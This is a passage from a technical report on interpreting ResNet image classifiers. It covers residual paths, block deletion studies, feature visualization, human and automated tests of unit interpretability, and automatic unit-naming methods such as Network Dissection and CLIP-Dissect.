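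These symmetries make a single network only slightly harder to read, because any order of the units will do and a reader can put the weights on a common scale before comparing them. Comparing two networks is harder. Git Re-Basin reorders the units of one trained network to match another's, so that averaging their weights gives a working network. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found that the merged networks lost much more performance than originally reported. Either the method misses the best order, or separately trained networks differ in more than the order of their units.

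### What the shortcuts add

The difficulties described so far apply to any deep convolutional network. In a ResNet, the shortcuts also make it harder to say where a unit's inputs come from.

The 1,024 channels that enter the third block of conv4_x are a running sum of the projection's output at the start of the stage and what each of the first two blocks added. If an activation in this sum is 3, the next convolution receives the same value whether the projection supplied all of it or the projection supplied 1 and the second block added 2.

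Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, worked out what this means for the network as a whole. Let $y_0$ be the input of three consecutive blocks and $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ what the blocks compute. Leaving out the ReLU after each addition, the output is

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big).$$

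If each block simply multiplied its input by a number $a_i$, this would become

$$y_3 = (1 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_1a_2 + a_1a_3 + a_2a_3 + a_1a_2a_3)\, y_0.$$

The eight terms correspond to eight paths from input to output, because the signal can go through each of the three blocks or around it. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ paths. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks and 65,536 paths, and ResNet-152 has 50 blocks and about $10^{15}$ paths. In ResNet-50, the third block of conv4_x comes after nine others, so its input arrives over 512 paths.

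The network can't be studied as a sum of 65,536 separate small networks, because real blocks contain ReLUs and the expression can't be multiplied out. Suppose $y_0 = 3$, the first block computes −2, and the second block applies $\max(0, z)$ to its input. The second block receives 3 − 2 = 1 and returns 1, but treating the two paths separately gives max(0, 3) + max(0, −2) = 3. Each path's contribution depends on what arrives over the others, so the 65,536 paths are not independent parts.

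### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues then tested how much a network depends on any one block. They trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, then removed a single block's computation but kept its shortcut, so the block's input passed straight through. For comparison, they removed single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, which had 128 channels throughout so that the remaining layers would still fit together.

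Removing any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing. Removing one block from the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference, though removing a block that shrinks the grids had a modest effect. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet behaved similarly, except that removing one of those blocks had a larger effect.

Veit and colleagues also removed several blocks at once, and the error rose smoothly with the number removed. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, the error was around 20%, about three times the complete network's 6.1%, although they describe this as a slight drop in performance. With 20 gone, performance dropped severely. In another test they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks of the same shape, and the error again rose gradually with the amount of shuffling. There is no reason to expect a plain network to keep working after such changes,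 since each of its layers receives only the output of the layer before it.

Veit and colleagues concluded that a ResNet resembles an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose answers are averaged. They also measured which paths matter for training. In the 54-block network, more than 95% of all paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. But the error signal that training sends backwards shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through, so almost all of it comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up 0.45% of the paths. When they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which kept the paths short, its error was 5.96%, about the same as the original network's.

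The last result is about training, but all 54 blocks are active in the finished network, and long paths may still affect its answers. ResNet-50 has only 16 blocks and probably depends more on each one, because layers change the signal more in shallower ResNets. Still, the deletions show that the 54-block network's accuracy can depend far more on one block than on another with equally complicated weights, which reading the weights would not reveal.

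### Blocks as gradual refinement

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that the blocks of a stage all work on the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the following blocks improve it. On this view, if channel 117 stands for some curve in the first block of a stage, it stands for the same curve in the last block, only more precisely. New kinds of features appear mainly between stages, at the projections. This explains why a block still works when the block before it is missing, since only one round of corrections is lost, and why shuffling blocks within a stage does limited harm.

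Researchers used 5,000 validation photographs to test whether the blocks within each stage of ResNet-50 estimate the same values. If they do, their errors should average out to zero. This was roughly true in the first three stages, where the spread of the errors also shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the early blocks' estimates were too low on average.

This is weaker support than it may seem, because a channel could respond to quite different photographs before and after a block and still have the same average. Some of the shrinking in spread is also automatic, since an activation near the end of a stage has fewer additions left to go through.

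Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, used a more direct test. For a block that adds a small change $F$ to the activations $h$, the error $L$ of the network becomes approximately

$$L(h + F) \approx L(h) + F \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

The change lowers the error if the last term is negative. In four kinds of residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, this term was consistently negative on average, most clearly in the later blocks. These blocks made small changes that often corrected the network's classification of photographs it had narrowly misclassified.

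In the two of the four designs that had no learned projections, the first block changed the activations by up to twice their original size, and removing it was catastrophic for performance. The 110-layer ResNet was much less sensitive to losing any one block. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that a few layers in a ResNet create new representations and the other blocks mostly refine them. In standard ResNets, the layers that create new representations are largely the projections.

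In ResNet-18, channels within the same block behave differently. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) examined them using feature visualization, which synthesizes an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. For each channel, Longon made one image for the incoming running sum and another for what the block adds, then measured the channel's response to each image after the addition and divided the first response by the second. If the responses are 6 and 2, the ratio is 3, and the channel has mostly kept its old feature. A ratio near 1 means the channel responds about equally to both images, and a ratio near 0 means the new feature has overwritten the old one.

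Blocks with a projection mostly overwrote the old features, as Greff and colleagues would predict. In most of the other blocks, some channels kept their old feature, some took on a new one and some mixed the two. Every channel in the last block was at the overwriting end of the scale, although the refinement view predicts continuity there. Longon's images suggest that the old and new features in that block are often similar, so the result may contradict the refinement view less than the ratios imply.

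Channels that kept their old feature through a block had smaller weights in the block's second convolution and in the normalization after it, so the block added little to them. Someone reading the weight file could notice this, but would learn only that these channels stay roughly the same, not what they respond to.

A mixing channel can combine responses to the same pattern at two sizes. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) found channels whose input to a block responds to a small version of a pattern, such as a slanted cylinder. The block adds a response to a larger version, so the channel's output responds to both. By this criterion, 23 of the 128 channels in one block of conv3_x and 46 of the 256 in one block of conv4_x combine sizes.

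Relative to the harm on normal photographs, replacing these channels' activations with constant averages did more harm on enlarged photographs than replacing those of random channels. The effect was small but consistent, and the criterion for selecting the channels relies on synthesized images. If the result holds up, the convolution weights of such a block describe only half of what the channel does, because the response to the small cylinder comes through the shortcut.

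### Whether a short description exists

A more pessimistic view is that better ways of reading the weights wouldn't help. A programmer can write the code that trains an object classifier in fewer than 100 lines, but the trained network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about the appearance of a thousand kinds of things. Nobody has a short formula for what makes a beagle look different from a foxhound, so a correct account of a network that can tell them apart may have to be nearly as long as the network. On this view, researchers should try to understand the learning rule, which is short, and give up on a short account of what it produces. Some neuroscientists suggest the same about brains.

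The argument is plausible for exact descriptions, but it is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt that it rules out useful descriptions. ResNets tolerate the loss of a block, so some of what the weights compute must be redundant or unimportant. The weights also contain regularities. Voss and colleagues could largely explain a family of texture-change detectors in InceptionV1 as different arrangements of two components, fine texture and smooth texture.

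A long description can also be readable. Twenty words for each of ResNet-50's 22,720 units would total about 450,000 words, which would take roughly 30 hours to read at 250 words per minute. The hard part would be making the descriptions accurate, and researchers have to find out by experiment how often that is possible.

The learning rule doesn't explain what a unit in a middle layer does either. PyTorch's training code is public, but it doesn't show when a unit in conv4_x is active or what would happen without that unit. Working this out from the code would require running the training on 1.28 million photographs, which would only produce the same unexplained weights.

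How readable the weights are depends partly on how the network was trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most weights forced to zero. This left each unit with only a few connections, which they could often interpret. That doesn't help with an existing ResNet-50, where none of the 2,304 weights of the unit in conv4_x were forced to zero. To interpret those weights, someone first has to show the network images to find out what the unit's 256 inputs respond to.

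## Finding what a single unit responds to, and testing whether people understand it

Researchers have two standard ways to find out what activates a unit in a middle layer. They search a large collection of photographs for the ones that activate it most, or they have a computer generate an image that strongly activates it. A person then has to guess what the pictures have in common. Both methods were in use for years before anyone measured how accurate those guesses were.

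### Photographs that activate the unit

To find the photographs that activate each unit most strongly, a program runs every photograph in a collection such as ImageNet through the network, reduces each unit's activation map to one number per photograph, sorts the photographs by that number and displays the top nine or so. This takes little compute because one pass through the collection covers all 22,720 units of ResNet-50.

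Ranking photographs by a unit's maximum activation can give a different order from ranking them by its mean activation. Suppose a unit in the 14 × 14 stage has an activation of 49 at one position of photograph A and zero at the other 195, and an activation of 1 at every position of photograph B. Photograph A ranks first by maximum (49 against 1), but B ranks first by mean (1 against 0.25). The experiments on single units described below all use the mean, which favours photographs where the pattern the unit responds to covers a lot of the picture.

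A bigger problem is that things in photographs rarely appear alone. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, which also have beaks and claws and tend to sit in front of leaves or sky. A viewer can't tell from nine pictures of birds which of these things the unit responds to.

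### Synthesizing an image

Feature visualization is supposed to solve this by producing an image that contains only what activates the unit. The computer starts from random noise and calculates the gradient, which is how much the activation would change with a small change in each pixel. Then it moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \frac{\partial \bar a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

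Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\bar a$ is the unit's mean activation and $\eta$ is the step size. Training uses nearly the same calculation but changes the parameters instead of the images.

The small edge detector from the start of this report can illustrate one step of gradient ascent. Before the ReLU, its output is half the filter's sum, minus 1, so the gradient is −0.5 for each of the two pixels on the left and 0.5 for each of the two on the right. For a patch with 3 and 4 in the top row and 3 and 5 in the bottom row, the output is 0.5. A step with $\eta = 1$ changes the top row to 2.5 and 4.5 and the bottom row to 2.5 and 5.5, which raises the output to 1.5. Further steps keep darkening the left side and brightening the right.

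For a first-layer filter, this procedure only reproduces the printed weights, but it also works for a unit in conv4_x, whose weights nobody can read. The computer traces the gradient back through all the layers in between and recalculates it at every step, because the gradient depends on the current image.

In a deep network the plain procedure tends to produce something that looks like noise to a person and still activates the unit strongly. Researchers therefore add regularizers, which are extra rules that push the result towards something recognizable. One is to shift and rotate the image slightly at random before each step. A fine pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the grid of pixels loses its effect when the image moves, while a curve or a snout keeps it. Another is to synthesize several images together and penalize them for looking alike, so that a unit with two unrelated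 preferences has a chance to show both. With both rules, the computer looks for images $x_1, \dots, x_m$ that maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \bar a\big(T(x_i)\big) \;-\; \lambda\, S(x_1, \dots, x_m),$$

where $T$ is the random shift and rotation, $S$ measures how similar the images are, and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity counts. If $\lambda$ is too small, all the images may come out the same. If it is too large, they no longer activate the unit much.

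People choose these rules and settings partly by what looks good, and did most of the tuning on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that fixed settings did not carry over well to other networks, and in extreme cases the best values differed between two units of the same layer. They had a program find the largest $\lambda$ at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. One batch of images took 2 to 90 minutes to compute.

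A visualization depends on both the unit and the regularizers, and a viewer can't tell from the picture which of them produced a given pattern.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Someone who understands a unit well enough to predict its behavior should be able to tell which of two new photographs activates it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that produce its lowest values, all of them either photographs or synthesized images. They then picked which of two further photographs, the query images, strongly activates the unit.

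The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthesized images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline that they expected the synthesized images to exceed.

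In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthesized images. When participants saw a single strongly activating image instead of eighteen reference images, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthesized image. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Units that the method's inventors had chosen as especially clear were only slightly easier than random ones, so the visualizations in published papers probably don't mislead readers about how clear a typical unit is.

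Photographs have an advantage here because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that their aim is to explain how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but a participant who mistakes the feather unit for a bird unit will still match birds with birds and get the answer right. The test can't distinguish this mistake from real understanding unless one of the query images shows a feather without a bird, or a bird without visible feathers. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants found the correct image, and that they didn't know why.

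### Visualizations that mislead

The synthesized images may have done worse because a network processes them differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which a unit's visualization has nothing to do with its response to photographs.

Their first construction starts from a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They trained a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesized images, which is easy because the synthesis starts from noise and never looks like a photograph along the way. Then they combined the three into a new unit

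$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max\big(0,\; F - k(1 - E)\big),$$

with a large constant $k$. Let $k = 100$, $D = 2$ and $F = 6$. For a photograph the first term is max(0, 2 − 100) = 0 and the second is 6, so $A$ responds to feathers. During feature visualization the first term is 2 and the second is max(0, 6 − 100) = 0, so the computer can raise the activation only by drawing a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, and its accuracy changed only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification they could make the units display the Mona Lisa.

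The second construction needs no classifier, because synthesized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 extra filters that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. All 512 units of one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy on photographs did not change.

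Nobody has reason to suspect that the ResNet-50 people download contains such a trick, and Geirhos and colleagues say that their scenario may rarely be plausible. But the second trick uses a gap in activation that they found in an ordinary network, so they also checked unmodified networks. A good visualization of a "cat" unit should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They found that visualizations mostly take different paths, and concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

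Taken literally, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 82% in the earlier experiment, since participants must have learned something from the synthesized images. Both results fit the weaker conclusion that a visualization is evidence about a unit, and that anyone who uses it to label the unit should check the label against photographs.

### Nine networks of different sizes

GoogLeNet is small and old, so its units might not be typical. There were also reasons to expect the units of larger models to be easier to understand. Models trained on more data make errors more like people's, and a larger network has more units, so it has less need to use one unit for several features.

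Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They also included ResNet-50, a wider version of it, the very deep convolutional network DenseNet-201, and a vision transformer. Two more were CLIP models, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions on 400 million examples instead of roughly a million ImageNet photographs. The last was a "robust" ResNet-50, trained to resist tiny image changes that would otherwise fool it.

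They drew 84 units at random from each network, choosing first a layer and then a unit within it so that the later layers, which have many units, would not dominate. They left out the very first convolutions, whose filters people can look at directly. Most of the activations came from before the ReLU, where values can be negative. Their published data cover 767 units in all.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, did the same two-choice task with 18 reference images. After practising, each worker answered 40 real questions and five easy ones to check that they were paying attention. About 30 people judged each unit. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks, which, among other things, removed workers who answered too fast or nearly always clicked the same side.

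With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. They did no better on networks with more parameters or more training data. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, although most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no visible relation to how predictable their units were.

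Zimmermann and colleagues found synthesized images less helpful than photographs for every network on which they tested both. They did not test synthesized images on the transformers, because no accepted method of synthesis existed for them. The robust ResNet-50 did clearly better with synthesized images than the ordinary one, as one would expect if robust training removes some of the noise-like patterns that interfere with gradient ascent, but photographs were still far more helpful.

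Some units in each network were much clearer than others, and nobody could say in advance which ones would be clear. Two plausible predictors failed when Zimmermann and colleagues tested them: whether a unit's activation is concentrated in one spot of the map, and whether the unit is active only rarely.

### Slightly less extreme photographs

The 80% accuracy is less encouraging than it sounds because this version of the task takes both its reference and query images from the extremes of a unit's range. The selection procedure sets aside the top 180 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs as references and the next 20 as query images.

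Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with the same references but less extreme query images. In the "medium" version, the query images came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so about 12,800 training photographs activated the unit more strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and came close to the 50% expected from guessing when they were synthesized images. With query images from the 95th and 85th percentiles, people did even worse with photographs as references. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test synthesized references at those percentiles. Units that were easy in the original version did not reliably stay easy.

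So the participants had mostly learned to recognize the photographs that produce a unit's most extreme activations, and the top nine are only 0.0007% of the training set. Photographs that produce moderate activations matter too, because the next layer multiplies those activations by the same weight.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the harder questions could be unfair. They would be if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else a little lower, because the references would then show the wrong thing. The researchers expected two kinds of behaviour to produce separate peaks in the distribution of activations, but for 15 random units of GoogLeNet they saw a single peak that tapers off smoothly.

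This is weak evidence. Two unrelated features can easily produce overlapping ranges of activation, which would add up to one smooth curve, and the harder questions were about two other networks. But if the objection is right, labeling units by their top images is even less reliable, because the label would miss a whole second feature.

### What it would cost to test every unit

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around US\$25,000. At the same rates per unit, testing ResNet-50's 22,720 units would take about 680,000 responses and cost \$81,000. Adding the three harder versions would bring the total to about \$325,000.

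A large laboratory could afford that, though not for every new set of weights. It would also produce only a score for how well people can predict each unit's responses from pictures, not a description of what the unit responds to.

### Replacing the participants with a program

A cheaper way is to have software do the two-choice task. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and whose ratings fit people's judgments well. For each query image $q$ they calculate its average similarity $s$ to the strongly activating references $E^+$ and subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating ones $E^-$:

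$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the query image that really activates the unit and $q^-$ is the other one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how far the program's probabilities are from 50%, and the researchers fitted it to people's answers for 5% of the units. Suppose $q^+$ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and $q^-$ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, and with $\alpha = 5$ the probability is 88%. A unit's score is the average over 20 such questions.

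The scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also tested the method on units that no one had judged before. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to judge them. As predicted, people found the first group much easier than randomly chosen units and the second group much harder.

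Scoring a whole network takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so the researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of around −0.5, so the smaller human study probably missed a real decline. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. In some networks, a separate group of units scores just above 0.5, meaning their top photographs have almost nothing visible in common.

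Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training. The average score of its units jumped to about 0.93 after the first round, then declined while the network's accuracy kept rising. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which are easy to recognize, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. Layers that were wide relative to the rest of their network had somewhat clearer units, which fits the idea that units are clearer when a layer has more of them, but larger networks were not clearer overall.

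### A flaw in the baseline and a different test

All these scores are based on the assumption that someone who knows nothing about what activates a unit would be right half of the time. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the exact middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the two query images. For example, if those references all show corn and so does one query image, the other query image must be the answer.

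Colin and colleagues point out that measuring from each network's own baseline reverses a ranking. In the study of nine networks, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and the transformer was 27 above its own. Knowing what gives a unit its lowest values tells people something about the unit, but in a ResNet the ReLU usually turns all those values into zero, so the next layer never receives them. The automated score also compares images with the weakly activating set, so it probably has the same flaw.

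In their own study, participants saw a synthesized image, the nine photographs that most activated a feature, and heat maps of where in those photographs it was active. They then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph, instead of doing the two-choice task. Clicking a spot with average activation scored 50, and clicking the strongest spot scored 100. Other participants described the feature in their own words. After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

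Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers and no convolutional networks. They tested directions in a layer's activations instead of single units. They found these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

| Model | What it learned from | Clicking score | Confidence when describing (1 to 5) |
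|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Photographs with category labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Photographs with category labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Photographs without labels | 71.0 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Photographs without labels | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Photographs with captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Photographs with captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |

The last four are general-purpose models, and all scored below ViT-B, which is the same size. The written descriptions showed the same pattern. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, even though those features had the lowest clicking score, so people may misunderstand a feature that seems clear to them.

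Colin and colleagues tested too few models to establish their conclusion that a model's ability and its interpretability are unrelated. The correlation between clicking score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not significant with only six models but is about the size of the one found across 835 networks. How concentrated a model's features are predicted its clicking score better than accuracy did. Models whose features are active in small, well-defined regions scored much higher, perhaps because viewers can see what to look at.

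### Unclear units or unhelpful pictures

All these experiments test a unit together with a way of showing what it responds to, so either could cause a low score. In the first experiment, people predicted the responses of the same GoogLeNet units better from photographs than from synthesized images. A better kind of picture might raise the scores further, and perhaps people could already understand the units of large networks with the right tool.

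Zimmermann and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that they used the two best and most common methods available and saw no benefit from scale with either. That still leaves open how clear the units would be with a better method. A stronger reply is that, with the same method, people score almost perfectly on some units of ResNet-50 and not far above chance on others, so at least part of the difficulty must lie in the units.

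Single units may also be the wrong thing to show. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of ResNet-50 in conv3_x, the average automated score rose from 0.854 for the original units to as much as 0.922 for the directions the autoencoders found. They saw no strong benefit on a layer of GoogLeNet that already scored 0.912. The improvement on ResNet-50 came with ten times as many items to explain.

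The 2023 experiment did not test a simpler remedy for the harder questions. Its reference images always came from the ends of the unit's range, even when the questions were about the 85th percentile. Researchers could keep those questions and replace some of the nine top photographs with ones from lower in the range. If accuracy recovered, much of the trouble would come from showing only extremes, which would be easy to fix right away. If it didn't, the photographs that activate a typical unit would have little in common that a person can see.

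## Giving each unit a name automatically

A person would need 379 hours to name all 22,720 units in ResNet-50 at one minute each, so researchers have programs choose the names. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this by comparing the places where a unit is active with regions of photographs that people had outlined and named.

### Comparing a unit with outlined regions

Bau and colleagues merged five existing image collections into one called Broden. It has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, objects and scenes. People had labelled most of these pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and a program assigned the colours. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

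The program then treats each unit as follows:

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation map.
2. It finds the value that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the outlines and marks the pixels where the unit reaches that value.
4. It compares the marked pixels with the pixels labelled for each concept and calculates their overlap.
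5. It gives the unit the name of the concept with the highest overlap, provided the overlap is above 0.04. The unit then counts as a detector for that concept.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. If $M$ is the set of marked pixels and $L$ the set of pixels labelled with the concept, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|},$$

where the bars stand for the number of pixels in a set, added up over the whole collection. Suppose the program marks 10,000 pixels for some unit, people labelled 20,000 pixels as water, and 5,000 pixels are in both sets. The union has 10,000 + 20,000 − 5,000 = 25,000 pixels, so the IoU is 5,000 / 25,000 = 0.2, and the unit is a water detector.

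The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. In this example, 1,154 shared pixels would have been enough, so the unit could count as a water detector with 88% of its marked pixels outside water. For very common concepts, the procedure is too strict. Only about 0.5% of pixels are marked for any unit, so a concept that covers 20% of all pixels can reach an IoU of at most about 0.025, even if every marked pixel lies on it. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks they compared, so the comparisons between networks are more reliable than the name of any one unit.

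### Detectors in ResNets

Bau and colleagues compared networks by their number of unique detectors, counting each concept once however many units detect it. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, added DenseNet-161, which came second.

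VGG-16 ranked first when Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in that layer and VGG-16 has 512, so 300 different concepts would be 15% of the units in ResNet-152 and 59% in VGG-16. Zhou and colleagues prefer the plain count of unique detectors because it better measures the variety of concepts in a network. Many units can share a name, so neither figure is the chance that a randomly chosen unit has one.

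Extra units probably explain some of ResNet's lead. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 units to 768, they found many more unique detectors, although widening further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Depth seems to help too, since later layers had more detectors for objects and scenes in ResNet-152 and the three other networks they examined at several depths.

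Networks trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts, had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest this is because recognizing a scene requires recognizing several objects in it.

Adding batch normalization to AlexNet made its units match concepts much less well. This may also affect ResNets, which use batch normalization after every convolution. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for training to spread a feature over several units. How features line up with units matters, since replacing the units of one AlexNet layer with random directions removed 80% of its unique detectors. ResNet-152 still had the most unique detectors, so its depth and width may outweigh the effect of batch normalization.

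To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images with the active regions highlighted and asked whether a name described most of them. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the program's names and 91% of names that other people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. These percentages cover only units that people had already found interpretable, 194 of 256 in the last convolutional layer and 57 of 96 in the first.

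The program did worse in early layers partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. It cannot name a unit correctly if the unit's concept is missing from Broden. It also gives each unit at most one concept, needs images with outlined regions, and ignores all but the top 0.5% of activations. Researchers later tried to remove these limits with other methods.

### Formulas instead of single concepts

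Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the outlines and the IoU but joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For unit 483 in the last stage of a ResNet-18, this gives "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The following made-up pixel counts, which continue the example above, show how each addition can raise the overlap with the unit's 10,000 marked pixels:

| Description | Pixels it covers | Shared with the unit | IoU |
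|---|---|---|---|
| water | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| water OR river | 23,000 | 7,000 | 0.27 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 15,000 | 6,500 | 0.35 |

"OR river" adds 3,000 pixels, most of which the unit responds to. "AND NOT blue" loses 500 shared pixels but removes 7,500 others.

There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. The program keeps the ten best formulas of one length, extends each with every concept in turn, and again keeps the ten best. It can miss the best formula if that formula begins with a combination that did not rank in the top ten.

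In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) measured how often that happens. Their program calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension of each unfinished formula could reach. If some formula is certain to reach 0.20 and nothing that begins with "cat" can exceed 0.15, the program discards all formulas that begin with "cat". The remaining formula is certain to be the best one that uses up to three concepts, within the usual restrictions on how concepts combine.

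The beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. But for the ResNet-18 units where the two searches disagreed, the optimal search raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077, so better searching does little about the poor overlap of these units with any short formula. The optimal search is also slow. It took about 96 minutes per unit on Broden, and at that rate ResNet-50 would need about four years of computing. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using a beam search first and looking for the optimal formula only for units that turn out to be interpretable.

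The wording of a formula can mislead even when its score is correct. For one unit, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. Broden has no examples of this, so it is unknown whether the unit does. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same overlap but excludes dining rooms only for flowers. Longer formulas don't solve the problem, because with no limit on length the best possible IoU approaches 1 for any unit.

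### Names without outlined regions

Outlining and naming the regions in thousands of photographs is expensive, and a new concept means more outlining. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the outlines with CLIP, the model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns any picture or text into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar when the text fits the picture. Their method has three steps:

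1. CLIP scores how well each word in a long list fits each photograph. The photographs need no labels, and the list can be the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The program records the unit's mean activation for each photograph.
3. It chooses the word whose scores best match the unit's activations.

The last step depends heavily on what counts as a match. The measure that worked best is based on

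$$\log p(t \mid B) - \lambda \log p(t),$$

where $p(t \mid B)$ is how well the word $t$ fits the photographs $B$ that most activate the unit, $p(t)$ is how well it fits the top photographs of the layer's units in general, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If "animal" and "dog" fit a unit's photographs equally well, but "animal" also fits those of many other units, the program chooses "dog".

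Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the final layer of ResNet-50, where the right name for each output is known. Choosing from the 1,000 category names, the method named 95.0% of the outputs exactly right. With plain cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing two lists of numbers, it got 15.9%. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places, the method named 58% of the outputs correctly, while Network Dissection named 44%, even though it had the outlines.

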